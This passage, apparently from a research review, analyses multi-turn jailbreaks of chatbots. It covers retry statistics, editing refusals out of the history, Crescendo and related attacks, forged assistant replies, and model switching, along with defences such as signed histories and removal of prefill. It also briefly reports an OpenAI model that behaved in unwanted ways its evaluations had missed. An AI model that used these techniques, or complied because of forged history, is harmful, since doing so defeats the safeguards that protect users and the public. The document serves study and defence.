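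If every attempt on a request succeeds with the same probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^K$$

With $p$ at 1%, the chance of at least one success reaches about 60% after 90 attempts. Nguyen and colleagues warn that the formula may not hold when an attacker adapts or when some requests are harder than others. Differences in difficulty clearly mattered in the Crescendo study, which also tested PAIR, an attack in which one model keeps rewording a single prompt for another. PAIR succeeded against GPT-4 in 40% of runs. If every task had been equally difficult, ten runs per task would have produced at least one success on 99% of the tasks. The actual figure was 76%, evidently because PAIR failed in almost every run on some tasks.

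Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, built these differences into the calculation. They give each request its own probability of success and assume that these probabilities follow a Beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. When the number of tries $N$ is large, the attack success rate is then approximately

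$$\text{ASR}(N) \approx 1 - c\,N^{-\alpha}$$

where $c$ is a constant that depends on $\alpha$ and $\beta$. A small $\alpha$ means that many requests have almost no chance of success on any one try, so further tries help slowly. Suppose an attack succeeds on 60% of requests within 100 tries. If all the requests were equally difficult, 1,000 tries would succeed on practically every one. With an $\alpha$ of 0.4, they would succeed on only about 84%.

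With this method, Feng and colleagues used 100 tries per request to predict the success rate after 1,000. Their average error was under 2 percentage points, compared with about 12 for a simpler method. They also found that the best attack can depend on the number of tries. Against GPT-4.1 mini, an attack that makes simple random changes to a request's text did worse than a more sophisticated one on the first try but had overtaken it by the fifteenth.

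Researchers disagree about the exact shape of the curve. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) argues that success does not follow a clean power law, and that the faster growth others have reported at high numbers of tries may come from their small datasets. Even a power law would not by itself show that the model is learning anything, because averaging over requests of unequal difficulty can produce one.

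*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024), which popularised the method of random changes, also found no significant relationship between the changes that worked and the content of the request. Models shown successful and failed versions identified no difference between them. Both results would be expected if those attacks succeeded mostly by luck. Gradual escalation uses meaningful questions instead of random changes, so luck may explain less of its success.

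### Taking the refusal out of the history

The four-step calculation assumed that a refusal has no effect on later attempts. In the earlier Bayesian example, the probability that slang fits the conversation was 71% after five looser notices. Suppose a refusal is nine times as likely in a conversation where slang doesn't fit as in one where it does. One refusal in the history then divides the odds by nine, from 243:99 to 27:99. This lowers the probability to about 21%, and editing the refusal out of the history brings it back to 71%.

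The same ratio can be applied to the four-step calculation. A 30% chance of acceptance means odds of 3:7. One refusal in the history lowers the odds to 3:63, or about 4.5%, and two refusals lower the chance to about 0.5%. A user who tries the first step five times by arguing in the same chat then has only a 34% chance of passing it, compared with 30% for a single try and 83% for a user who deletes each refusal by editing before trying again. If refusals counted this heavily, extra attempts would help little unless the user could also remove the failed ones.

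The 1/9 is an invented number, however, and the evidence on how much earlier refusals matter is mixed. Tang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-turn Jailbreaking via Global Refinement and Active Fabrication*, observed that models were more likely to refuse a question when the conversation history contained refusals or safety warnings. They therefore designed an attack that drops exchanges the model keeps refusing and removes warnings from its other replies.

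They measured the effect of this cleaning on 50 harmful requests. Adding it to a fixed series of questions raised the success rate by 4 to 14 percentage points on five of six models and lowered it by 2 points on the sixth, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Each request accounts for 2 points, so a gain of 4 points represents only two requests. Revising the questions during the conversation raised the rate by 6 to 40 points. On average, the revisions added about 18 points and the cleaning about 6.

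These figures suggest that, in this attack, finding a better question mattered more than removing signs of resistance. But they don't isolate the effect of an ordinary edit. The cleaning also rewrites replies that weren't refusals, which most chat products don't allow, and the revisions include rewording questions after a refusal.

Jordan's main experiment comes closer to isolating it. It tested the door-in-the-face technique, in which a person makes a large request, is refused, and then asks for something smaller. People are more likely to agree to the smaller request after refusing the larger one. Jordan prepared 60 requests for a critical opinion about a class of institutions and put each one to nine models, sometimes directly and sometimes after an exaggerated version that the model was expected to refuse. Deleting the exaggerated request and its reply would leave the same conversation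 as asking directly, so the difference between the two conditions shows what such an edit would do.

| Model | Compliance with the earlier exchange left in | Compliance without it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 65.8% | 29.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32.3% | 6.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.8% | 29.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 43.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.7% | 24.7% |

Removing the refusal would help the user on the last three models in the table, as Tang and colleagues would predict, but would hurt on the two Opus models and two other Anthropic models. The retreat to a smaller request seems to explain part of this, because a refusal on an unrelated subject raised compliance less on every model.

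The benefit of leaving a refusal in place also disappeared when Jordan used each model's own refusals on public test collections, where most requests were for something usable, such as instructions or code. None of the six models complied significantly more often after refusing a larger request, and Opus 5 complied 13.3 points less often. For the kind of content that safeguards mainly restrict, a refusal in the history seems to reduce compliance or make no difference.

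Jordan also cites an earlier analysis by Singhania and colleagues, in which attack success fell from 54.7% to 6.6% when the model's first reply was a refusal. That gap probably overstates the effect of the refusal itself, because a request that the model strongly resists is more likely both to be refused at the start and to fail later.

### Separating an attack from its search budget

The automated Crescendo attack's 56.2% success rate on GPT-4, mentioned earlier, is an average over all runs. If a task counts as broken when at least one of its ten runs succeeds, the rate rises to 98%, or 49 of the 50 tasks. The higher rate reflects nine more runs of each task, in addition to the edits within each run.

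Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, tried to find out how much of the reported success of such attacks comes from their search budgets. They rebuilt five multi-turn attacks in a common framework and ran them on GPT-4o, GPT-5 and two sizes of Llama 3, using 159 harmful requests from HarmBench. The attacks were Crescendo, X-Teaming, ActorBreaker, the foot-in-the-door attack by Weng and colleagues, and Chain of Attack, which refines its questions to bring the conversation closer in meaning to the target request.

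The researchers first ran each of the five attacks with its original settings and up to 50 interactions with the model. They then limited all five to three retries per turn and ten interactions in total, with no restarts after a failure. They also replaced each attack's own judge with a stricter test that required three different judges to agree that the attack had succeeded. The results for GPT-5 show how much these choices matter.

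| Attack on GPT-5 | Original budget, own judge | Limited budget, own judge | Limited budget, all three judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% | 11.3% |
| Foot-in-the-door | 71.1% | 65.4% | 7.6% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 10.7% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 18.3% |

Chain of Attack fell from first place to third and foot-in-the-door fell from second place to last, while Crescendo rose from last place to second. On the other three models, Crescendo came first under the strictest conditions.

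With the smaller budget, success rates across all four models fell on average by about 29 percentage points for ActorBreaker, 23 for X-Teaming and 20 for Chain of Attack. When a conversation fails, these attacks normally switch to a new approach or go back repeatedly. Much of their reported success therefore came from repeated attempts. The success rate fell by only about 4 points for Foot-in-the-door and did not fall for Crescendo.

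The limited budget still allowed Crescendo three retries per turn, so its stability doesn't show that it works without search. The budget did rule out restarts, but the four-step calculation suggests that these are an inefficient way to use messages anyway. The comparison therefore shows that Crescendo can do without restarts and long conversations, but not how it would perform if every refusal stayed in the history.

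The judges mattered even more for some attacks. With the original budgets, requiring all three judges to agree lowered the success rate of foot-in-the-door by 59 to 69 points, depending on the model, but lowered Crescendo's by only 5 to 9. Tang and colleagues found an even larger gap for Crescendo in their tests on HarmBench. Its success rate averaged 96.7% when they counted every reply without a refusal phrase, but 8.9% when they counted only replies that a judge model gave its highest score for harmfulness. A search that stops at the first apparent success is especially vulnerable to a lenient judge, since each extra attempt adds another chance of a false positive.

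Zhang and colleagues then replaced the parts of Crescendo one at a time with parts from the other attacks. Replacing the part that writes the questions had the largest effect, lowering success substantially. Replacing the rules for rewording a failed question, or those for deciding whether to continue, retry or restart, had a more moderate effect. The two strongest question writers, from Crescendo and X-Teaming, write each question during the conversation, based on the model's replies. The other three attacks plan their questions in advance.

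This is a problem for the simplest version of the search view, in which only the number of attempts matters. But better questions also make a search more efficient. If they raised the chance of acceptance in the four-step example from 30% to 50%, a single pass would succeed 6% of the time instead of 0.8%, and editing with up to five tries per step would succeed 88% of the time instead of 48%. The experiment doesn't show whether Crescendo's questions work because they build on the accumulated conversation or because each one is a better guess.

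Another of their comparisons fits the search view better. X-Teaming lists different strategies and uses a new one for each run, whereas Crescendo follows one general strategy and relies on randomness to vary its conversations. The researchers ran both kinds of question writer repeatedly under the same control rules. Crescendo's reached a high success rate within the first few runs, while X-Teaming's improved more gradually to a similar level, so random variation within one strategy was about as useful as a deliberate list of alternatives.

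The researchers also combined Crescendo's question writer with X-Teaming's rules for rewording and retrying. The combination had the highest success rate on 19 of 21 models, ahead of both original attacks. The benefits of good questions and well-managed retries apparently add up.

Going back to an earlier turn isn't always much better than continuing the conversation. Wei and colleagues found that returning failed X-Teaming attacks to their best earlier turn raised the success rate by 10.5 points, compared with 8.8 points for continuing from the end.

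There is also some evidence that a conversation adds something that repeated attempts can't explain. *MultiBreak* (2026), a collection of multi-turn attacks for safety testing, compares multi-turn conversations with single prompts that had the same harmful aims, with one attempt allowed for each. The conversations succeeded more often, and a difference in the number of complete attempts can't explain that result. The size of the advantage does depend partly on the quality of the one automated generator that produced the single prompts.

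### Limits on edits and retries

If repeated attempts are the problem, the most direct remedy is to allow fewer of them. In the four-step example, reducing the tries per step from five to two would cut the chance of success from 48% to 7%. But a user who used ten chats, with two tries per step in each, would still have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once. To enforce the limit, a company would therefore need to recognise related attempts across chats, and perhaps across accounts.

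Of these studies, *MT-JailBench* comes closest to testing such a limit, because it compares attacks under different budgets. On GPT-5, the smaller budget nearly halved X-Teaming's success but had no effect on Crescendo's. However, the researchers changed several limits at once, did not redesign the attacks to make the best use of the smaller budget, and did not measure the effect on ordinary users.

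ChatGPT reportedly lets users edit only their latest message. This limit would do little to stop this kind of search, because after a refusal the latest message is the one the user wants to change. It mainly affects users who realise several turns later that they went in the wrong direction.

A service could also make its replies less random, so that regenerating would usually produce the same refusal. Users could still reword the request, though, and the regenerate button would be much less useful to people who want a different draft of a harmless text.

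Chat software could also keep track of refusals when a user edits a message. It often keeps the abandoned branches already, so it could put the earlier refusal back into the model's input. Jordan's results suggest that this would be unreliable, since some models became more willing to grant certain requests after a refusal. It would probably be safer to give the record of refusals to a separate filter, which could treat the fifth rewording of a refused request more strictly than the first. None of these studies tested such a system, and no company seems to have announced one.

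Both limits and memory would cause problems for people whose requests the model wrongly refused. The prompts that received inconsistent replies in Jordan's test came from benign and controversial collections, so a second try can get a legitimate request answered. If a library user asks an ambiguous question about medicines, then rewrites it to explain that it is for a display of historical books, the system should probably consider the new wording afresh. A system with a strict memory of refusals could treat the clarification as an attempt to get round the safeguard.

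Developers should also welcome some rewrites. Jordan took 265 refused requests for usable material and rewrote them as requests for explanations of the same topics. The model no longer refused 263 of them. A system that counted only the number of attempts would penalise users for this kind of change, even though the model would answer the new request.

Frequent refusals can also damage trust in a chatbot. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) cites earlier research in which people found brief, unexplained refusals more frustrating and less useful than more informative ones. It also suggests that an occasional refusal may seem cautious, but repeated refusals may seem incompetent. A service that limits retries could therefore help users by explaining why it refused and what kind of request it could accept.

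Anthropic has introduced a feature that resembles a limit on persistence. *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025) announced that August that the two models could end conversations in Anthropic's consumer chat products. Anthropic developed the feature mainly as a precaution in case the models have interests that deserve moral concern, though it also mentioned relevance to safeguards. It told Claude to end a chat only when the user asked it to, or as a last resort in extreme cases after several attempts to redirect the user had failed.

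Once Claude has ended a conversation, the user can't send another message in it. But they can start a new chat immediately, or edit and retry earlier messages to create new branches of the ended conversation. Anthropic kept this second option so that people would not lose important long-running conversations. A user searching for a message that works can therefore still go back and rewrite earlier ones, which takes less effort than continuing the conversation.

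## The view that the flaw is trust in a history the user can write

According to the third explanation, a user can write an agreeable reply, attribute it to the model, and hope that the model continues as though it had agreed. By contrast, a user who edits and retries still has to get the model to write every reply.

Russinovich and Salem (2025) made this case in *Jailbreaking is (Mostly) Simpler Than You Think* with the Context Compliance Attack, which needs no gradual steps. The model receives a short fabricated history in which it appears to have offered material it would normally refuse to provide, and the user accepts the offer.

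The researchers tried the attack on models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and others. The 11 tasks included writing a racist manifesto, a phone scam and ransomware. They made up to five attempts at each task per model and checked the outputs by hand. Microsoft's *Jailbreaking is (mostly) simpler than you think*, a blog version of the paper, lists results for 20 models on ten of the tasks. The attack succeeded in 162 of the 200 combinations of model and task. It worked on all ten tasks for eight models and on at least six for ten more. Only the two Llama 2 models, the oldest Meta models in the test, refused every task.

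A task counted as broken if one of five tries succeeded, so repeated attempts could account for some of these results, but probably not many, because most tasks succeeded on the first try. A bigger gap is that the researchers didn't report how often the same models complied when asked directly, or after a real conversation on the same subject. The results show that an invented reply is often enough to get a model to comply, but without those comparisons we can't tell how much the reply adds.

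Llama 2's resistance is also odd, because real turns about profanity had made Llama 2 70B almost certain to comply in the swear-word test, yet the invented reply couldn't get it to write a profane rant. The two requests were worded differently, so the comparison is rough, but invented agreement evidently can't always replace a real conversation.

Russinovich and Salem blame the stateless design of most developer interfaces, in which the provider accepts the history it receives without checking it. Providers chose this design because it is efficient and easy to scale.

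### Changing the question or inventing the answer

When the staff member in the library example reworded a failed request, the edit changed what the user had asked, and the bot could still have refused. Replacing the bot's stiff notice in turn 1 with a slangy one leaves the user's request unchanged and makes it look as though the bot had agreed to write that way.

In the four-step calculation, a user who edits refused messages, with up to five tries per step, completes all four steps 48% of the time. If the user also writes the bot's first three acceptances, only one step remains, and up to five tries at it succeed 83% of the time, provided the bot responds to invented replies as it does to its own.

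The Bayesian example shows why it perhaps shouldn't. There, each looser notice tripled the odds that slang fits the conversation, because the bot was likelier to write one if slang did fit. A notice that the user wrote carries no such information, since the user would have written it either way. Suppose a genuine reply is loose 60% of the time where slang fits and 20% of the time where it doesn't. Suppose also that half the replies in such histories are inventions, which are always loose. The ratio then falls from 3 to

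$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 1}{0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 1} = \frac{0.8}{0.6} \approx 1.33$$

After five looser notices, the probability that slang fits would be about 4% instead of 71%. A model that treats every history as genuine uses the higher ratio even when anyone could have written the replies. But a library also teaches its bot a house style with sample notices presented as the bot's own replies, and a bot that discounted replies it never gave would be harder to teach.

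### Whether the apparent author matters

Invented replies add text to the model's context, so ordinary in-context learning might explain their effect without any trust in the history. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Wei, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) reports comparisons that help to separate these two explanations. It covers models from 2023 and 2024 and calls the practice chat history tampering.

In one test, researchers asked models whether they agreed with stereotypes about various groups. Vicuna, an open model built on Llama 2, agreed 7% of the time. When the researchers put two agreeing replies on the same topic into its history, it agreed 69% of the time.

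They then placed two such examples inside a single user message, once formatted like earlier turns and once without that formatting. With the formatting, several models agreed with stereotypes they normally rejected. Without it, only the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna changed much. The examples were the same, so it seems to matter whether the model reads them as its own past replies. But the formatting may also have made the examples easier to recognise as questions and answers, which would help in-context learning.

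In another comparison, the researchers made harmful requests using an invented conversation, which they presented either openly, as a dialogue for the model to continue, or as if it were real history. Passing it off as history raised the success rate from 53% to 73% on Vicuna 7B and from 39% to 91% on ChatGLM2 6B, but lowered it from 82% to 73% on InternLM 7B. These rates are probably too high because they count every reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, but the first two differences are large.

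Invented consent combined only with a blunt order to ignore instructions succeeded 66% of the time on Vicuna 7B, but at most 2% of the time on Llama 2 13B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, which have stronger safety training. The study's headline success rates of 97% and 98% come from combining invented consent with a method that disguises sensitive words. On Llama 2 13B, the disguise alone succeeded 68% of the time, and adding invented consent raised this to 93%.

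Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogue Injection Attack*, tested two further ways of using an invented history. In one, an earlier reply contains the beginning of a compliant answer and the user asks the model to continue, which imitates a prefill. In the other, the model has to write something harmless before the answer, because the researchers had found that a compliant opening becomes more likely after harmless text. With ten queries per request, their attack succeeded on 89% of requests to Llama 3.1 8B and 82% of requests to GPT-4o. The table shows the results with one query on AdvBench, a collection of 520 harmful requests.

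| Model | Invented beginning of an answer | Delayed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 57.1% | 60.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0% | 65.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.0% | 22.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 21.7% | 73.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 90.6% | 28.7% |
| GPT-4o | 13.3% | 52.8% |

Meng and colleagues suspect that Meta trained Llama 3.1 to resist imitated prefills, since the first method stopped working on the 8B version. But the method worked better on the 70B version than on its predecessor, so any such training had uneven results. All these models receive their history the same way, as text with role labels. This stateless design makes the attack possible, but whether the same method succeeds 90.6% of the time or never must depend largely on how each developer trained its model.

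### Carrying a history from one model to another

A more compliant model can write the invented replies instead of the user. In *CHASE*, a 2026 AI conference paper, Hao, Li and colleagues tested this on seven models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B. They first led Qwen1.5 72B, which they chose because it was easy to steer, through conversations of four increasingly harmful turns. They then gave each of the other models these conversations as its own history and asked for more detail.

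The attack succeeded on 81.0% to 98.3% of the AdvBench requests, depending on the model, while direct requests succeeded on at most 1.3%. A reply counted as a success only if two automated judges flagged it and at least three of five specialists agreed. The researchers could try up to six histories for each request, though they needed only two or three queries on average. The last message also told the model not to refuse, so the rates reflect the combined effect of the borrowed history and that instruction.

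The target models did more than repeat the borrowed conversations. On a five-point scale, a judge rated their replies an average of 0.12 to 0.29 points more harmful than those conversations.

Attacks succeeded much less often when the history was openly harmful. When Hao and colleagues replaced their gradual conversations with histories produced by two other attacks, which they noticed were obviously harmful, success on AdvBench fell to 18–22% for one and 30–64% for the other. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, adding examples of harmful answers to the invented consent lowered the success rate on Vicuna 7B from 66% to 37%.

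If models simply accepted their history as a record of what they would do, a blatant record should have worked at least as well as a gradual one. It did not, which suggests that the content also has to look acceptable, as the first explanation holds. Russinovich and Salem showed that an invented reply can replace the gradual approach, but in the CHASE tests the gradual conversation still helped even when another model had supplied it.

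Some chat products make this kind of transfer easy by letting users switch models mid-conversation. Suppose the library offers an old bot that readily writes slang and a newer one that follows the style rule. A staff member could get three slangy notices from the old bot and then switch to the new one. The notices would appear in the new bot's history, labelled as its own replies.

A post on an AI safety forum, written around the end of 2025, argued that such a service is therefore only as secure as the weakest model it offers. The writer had found that Anthropic's consumer chatbot prevented users from switching models during a chat, while ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok allowed it, though these products may have changed since then. Someone who replied expected that the technique would soon stop working on models that reason before answering. CHASE supports the argument in principle,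 but all seven of its target models date from 2024 or earlier, so it provides little evidence of how a current model would react after a switch.

Anthropic's developer interface lets each model read the private reasoning of only some others, according to the company's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*. A conversation keeps its reasoning when it moves from Opus 5.5 up to the more capable Fable 5.1, but loses it when it moves down from Fable 5.1. These limits mainly protect the stronger models' reasoning. They don't remove the weaker model's visible replies, which were the concern in the forum post.

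### Server-held histories, signatures and prefill

If the flaw is trusting a history that the user can write, the provider can fix it by keeping the only copy. The user then sends just the new message and cannot overwrite earlier replies. Microsoft wrote that its own Copilot and OpenAI's ChatGPT work this way and are not susceptible to the Context Compliance Attack.

OpenAI and Anthropic make server-held history optional for developers, so an attacker with an API key would avoid it. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) present message threads, whose trial began on 2 November 2026, as a way to send smaller requests and get faster replies. Russinovich and Salem also point out that storing every user's chats is expensive. Anthropic deletes a thread within an hour of its last use.

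Keeping the history on the server may not stop a user from imitating one, because a false reply can reach the model inside the user's message while the provider's copy of the history stays accurate. *Hidden in Plain Sight* describes a harmless test of this. The researchers held a short conversation with a model, sent a message containing an invented exchange, and asked the model to repeat its last reply. With the most effective layouts, GPT-3.5 gave the invented reply 98% of the time and Llama 3 8B 92% of the time. The researchers used developer interfaces but changed only what a website visitor could change. Newer models and filters may do better.

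A provider can also let developers keep the history and check it when it comes back. Russinovich and Salem propose cryptographic signatures for this. After each turn, the provider computes a short code from the whole conversation and a secret key $k$:

$$\tau_t = \text{MAC}_k(s, q_1, r_1, \ldots, q_t, r_t)$$

A MAC, or message authentication code, is a standard way to detect changes to a text. The developer's software sends $\tau_t$ back with the history, and the provider repeats the calculation. If even one letter has changed, the codes don't match and the provider rejects the request. Nobody without the key can compute a valid code for an invented reply.

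Such codes wouldn't prevent a user from editing their own messages. In the library example, the staff member could return the first three turns with the valid code $\tau_3$ and add a new fourth request. To stop this, the provider would also have to keep a record that the conversation had gone further. Signing would block invented consent, but a patient user could still search for a wording that works.

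No major provider seems to have adopted this proposal in full. Anthropic comes closest with a check on its models' reasoning, which its interface returns to developers in encrypted blocks. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a request fails if a developer sends a block back without the same instructions, tools and messages that came before it. The check applies to all accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November 2026. On Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it applies by default only to accounts created since 31 August 2026.

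Anthropic introduced the check to prevent distillation, in which someone trains another model on Claude's outputs without permission, and it is not a general safeguard against jailbreaks. A developer can have the affected blocks removed, and the request then goes through with the edited history. The check also protects only histories that contain such blocks, so it would have no reasoning to verify in a history where every reply is invented. AWS's *Thinking encryption*, a guide to using Claude through Amazon's cloud, explains that developers can usually leave out the blocks from earlier turns.

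Withdrawing prefill, as Anthropic has done, removes the most direct way to attribute invented text to a model. *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), a change log from the software company Agno, confirms that the restriction also applies when developers use Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud. But Meng and colleagues had already shown a way around such a restriction, which was to move the invented beginning of a reply into an earlier reply. This was the more effective of their two methods against Gemma 2 9B.

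| Remedy | Use in 2026 | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| History on the server | Standard in ChatGPT and Copilot, according to Microsoft; optional for developers at OpenAI and Anthropic | Developers can still send their own history, and users can imitate one in a message |
| Check for changes to the history | Anthropic's newest models, for histories that include encrypted reasoning | Developers can remove the reasoning and keep their edits |
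| No prefill | Anthropic, from Claude 4.6 onward | Invented replies earlier in the history |

A simpler defence doesn't require proving who wrote the history. When Hao and colleagues began every user message with a reminder to refuse harmful questions, including those that arise through the conversation history, their attack's success rate on AdvBench fell to between 3.8% and 15.4%. Checking the messages with Llama Guard 3 left the success rate much higher, between 68.5% and 78.8%.

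The researchers argue that commercial services rarely use such reminders because they make ordinary answers worse, but their figures suggest that the effect is fairly small. On a test of whether a model answers harmless questions and refuses harmful ones, GPT-4o's score fell from 98.2% to 97.1% with the reminder, and to 82.0% with Llama Guard. The researchers tested the reminder only against their standard attack, and an attacker who knew about it might find a way to counter it.

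### Legitimate edits, open models and genuine histories

Developers often have good reasons to change a conversation's history. Anthropic lists several in its explanation of the new check, such as replacing the early part of a long conversation with a summary, inserting reminders, and changing the tools a model can use. To allow for such changes, Anthropic now offers signed summaries and ways to add instructions or tools without altering earlier messages. These cover the common cases, but developers must rewrite software that used to work to use each one.

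Prefill had legitimate uses beyond fixed formats. Anthropic's guide for older models, *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, also recommended it for skipping introductions and keeping a character consistent in role-play. ProAndMax complained in *Fixing the Claude 4.6 prefilling removal with one import change* that the option had disappeared without a transition period, and wrote a tool that converts old prefills into instructions.

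None of these controls works on an open model running on the user's own computer. Russinovich and Salem suggest redesigning such models to reject any history without a valid signature, but this would be hard to enforce because anyone with the weights can modify the model. Hao and colleagues excluded attackers with this level of access from their study because they could simply remove the safeguards.

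The most serious objection is that a user can steer a conversation without falsifying any of it. In the manual Crescendo tests on ChatGPT and Gemini, the models wrote all their own replies. The library bot also shifted from formal English to slang without any invented replies, and a conversation that switches models midway still accurately records what the service wrote. A signature would confirm all these histories as authentic.

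CHASE itself began with genuine conversations. Asking its four questions in a single message bypassed Qwen1.5 72B's safeguards on 72.1% of the AdvBench requests. Spreading them over two turns raised this to 90.8%, three turns to 94.6%, and four turns to 100%. Qwen wrote every reply in those conversations, so the increase can't have come from a false record.

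## The view that safety training covers too few long conversations

In the CHASE tests, Qwen1.5 72B answered more harmful questions when they arrived in separate turns than in one message. According to the fourth explanation, this kind of result occurs because refusal training consisted mostly of short exchanges. A request in the fifteenth turn of a conversation looks different from those examples, so the model's training to refuse may not carry over to it.

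A model's general training covers a much wider range of text than its safety training, so the model can answer some inputs that it hasn't learned to refuse. Researchers call this mismatched generalisation. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AMT-X*, cite this account from earlier research and suggest that long adversarial conversations are well suited to exploiting the gap.

If the explanation is right, refusals should weaken in long conversations even when nobody rewrites a message, retries a request or invents a reply. How chatbots behave in ordinary use is therefore important evidence.

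### Long chats in ordinary use

Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine in February 2023. *The new Bing & Edge*, the company's blog post about the first week, reported that the chatbot could become repetitive in sessions of 15 or more questions, or give replies that were unhelpful or outside the intended tone. Microsoft suggested that this happened because very long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and because the model sometimes reflected the tone of the user's messages. The company thought the tone problem took a lot of prompting to produce, so most users wouldn't see it.

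In its next post, Microsoft announced a limit of five chat turns per session and 50 per day. Users also had to clear the context at the end of each session so that the model wouldn't get confused. Microsoft said that the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. A few days later, it added that internal testing would not typically find such long and intricate sessions. By April, it was calling the problem "conversational drift" in *The new Bing* (2023), a document about its safety measures.

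The remark about internal testing fits the fourth explanation, because a company that rarely tests long conversations probably rarely trains its model on them. But neither cause Microsoft named concerns safety training. A model that copies the user's tone is following a pattern in the text, as the first explanation predicts.

After cases in which people had used ChatGPT during acute crises, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT correctly directs a user to a suicide hotline when they first mention their intent, but after many messages over a long period it might give an answer that goes against its safeguards.

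OpenAI presumably used "degrade" to mean that the training has less influence on the reply when the history is long, since a conversation doesn't change the model's weights. Its admission should be taken seriously because it had access to an enormous number of real conversations and little reason to exaggerate the problem. However, it gave no figures and did not explain the cause. The conversation in its example also stays on one distressing subject, so the accumulated content could have weakened the safeguards as much as the length did.

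Long tests still missed some problems in 2026. OpenAI described an internal model, designed to work alone for very long periods, that behaved in unwanted ways the company's existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, wrote new evaluations based on what it had seen, and strengthened the safeguards before restoring access. The model was carrying out long tasks rather than chatting, so the case is only indirect evidence about refusals.

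### The same task in one message or several

Conversations also affect how well models do harmless work. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models 600 tasks, such as writing code, querying a database and solving arithmetic problems. In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, but two melt every 15 minutes, and he wants to know when he will have 60. Sometimes the model received the whole problem at once. In other runs, a simulated user first asked how long until Jay was ready, then supplied the facts one message at a time.

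Every model did worse when the information arrived gradually, and scores fell by 39% on average. The rewording did not cause the drop, because models kept about 95% of their original performance when the researchers gave them the same facts as a list in a single message.

The researchers ran each task ten times to separate ability from reliability. They measured ability by the 90th percentile of the scores, roughly the model's best performance, and unreliability by the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. In the gradual version, ability fell by 16% on average, while unreliability more than doubled. The models could often still do the tasks, but good and bad runs of the same task differed by about 50 points out of 100.

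If refusals become similarly inconsistent, users gain more from regenerating replies late in a conversation than at the start. Making replies less random may not help much. Using the least random setting reduced GPT-4o's unreliability from 17.8 points to 2.8 when it received a task in one message. When the information arrived gradually, GPT-4o's unreliability fell only from 41.0 to 31.8, and GPT-4o mini's did not improve. This is probably because any small difference in an early reply becomes part of the history for every later one.

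Laban and colleagues did not test refusals, and the newest models they tested date from 2025. They also traced the problem to several behaviors, apart from any lack of training. The models answered before they had enough information, relied too heavily on their own earlier mistakes, paid too much attention to the first and last turns, and wrote long replies full of assumptions. The reliance on earlier mistakes is close to what the first explanation describes.

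Conversation length mattered surprisingly little. When the researchers split 31 tasks into two to eight messages, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini became unreliable with just two. If refusals behave the same way, developers trying to close the gap need training examples in which the user gets to a harmful request in two or three turns, not only very long conversations.

### How drift differs from deliberate steering

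Laban's simulated user wanted a correct answer, and most of Bing's early testers presumably wanted useful search results. Someone who steers a chatbot deliberately has a target, builds on the replies that help and discards the rest. Drift happens without a target, so its results vary. Bing sometimes became repetitive, and in the library example a long conversation could make the bot more formal instead of less.

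The difference can be put in symbols. Let $R(h)$ be the probability that a model handles a sensitive request safely after the history $h$. Drift is a fall in the average safety of ordinary conversations as the number of turns $t$ grows:

$$\bar{R}_t = \mathbb{E}_{h \sim D_t}[R(h)]$$

Here $D_t$ is the distribution of histories that ordinary users produce in $t$ turns. An attacker looks for the history in which the model is weakest:

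$$R^{\min}_t = \min_{h \in H_t} R(h)$$

where $H_t$ is the set of all the histories the attacker could produce in $t$ turns. A developer can raise the average a great deal without changing this minimum. Suppose a model responds safely in 95% of long conversations. Someone who simply tried such conversations at random would need about 20 on average to get an unsafe reply, and someone who had learned what the other 5% have in common would need far fewer.

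Attacks also seem to take fewer turns than drift. Bing's trouble appeared after about 15 questions, whereas X-Teaming usually succeeded against Llama-3.3-70B within five turns. If a shortage of training examples explains both, models must have seen too few long conversations and also too few short ones in which a series of innocent requests leads to a harmful one.

### Training on whole conversations

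Automated attacks can provide such examples. ActorAttack plans a network of related subjects, or "actors", through which it can approach a harmful request without revealing its purpose. X-Teaming uses several cooperating models to plan an attack and adapt it along the way. Shen and colleagues note that both projects turned their attacks into safety training datasets, SafeMTData and XGuard-Train.

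A simple way to make training data from an attack is to find the reply at which the conversation goes wrong and replace it with a refusal, or with an answer that leaves out the harmful part. The developer then adjusts the model's weights to make the replacement more likely, by reducing

$$L = -\sum_j \log P(r_j^* \mid h_j)$$

where $r_j^*$ is the desired reply in example $j$ and $h_j$ is everything the model reads before it. In a short exchange, $h_j$ contains little more than the harmful request. In a longer one, it also contains the earlier requests and the model's own helpful replies, so the model learns to refuse even though it has cooperated up to that point.

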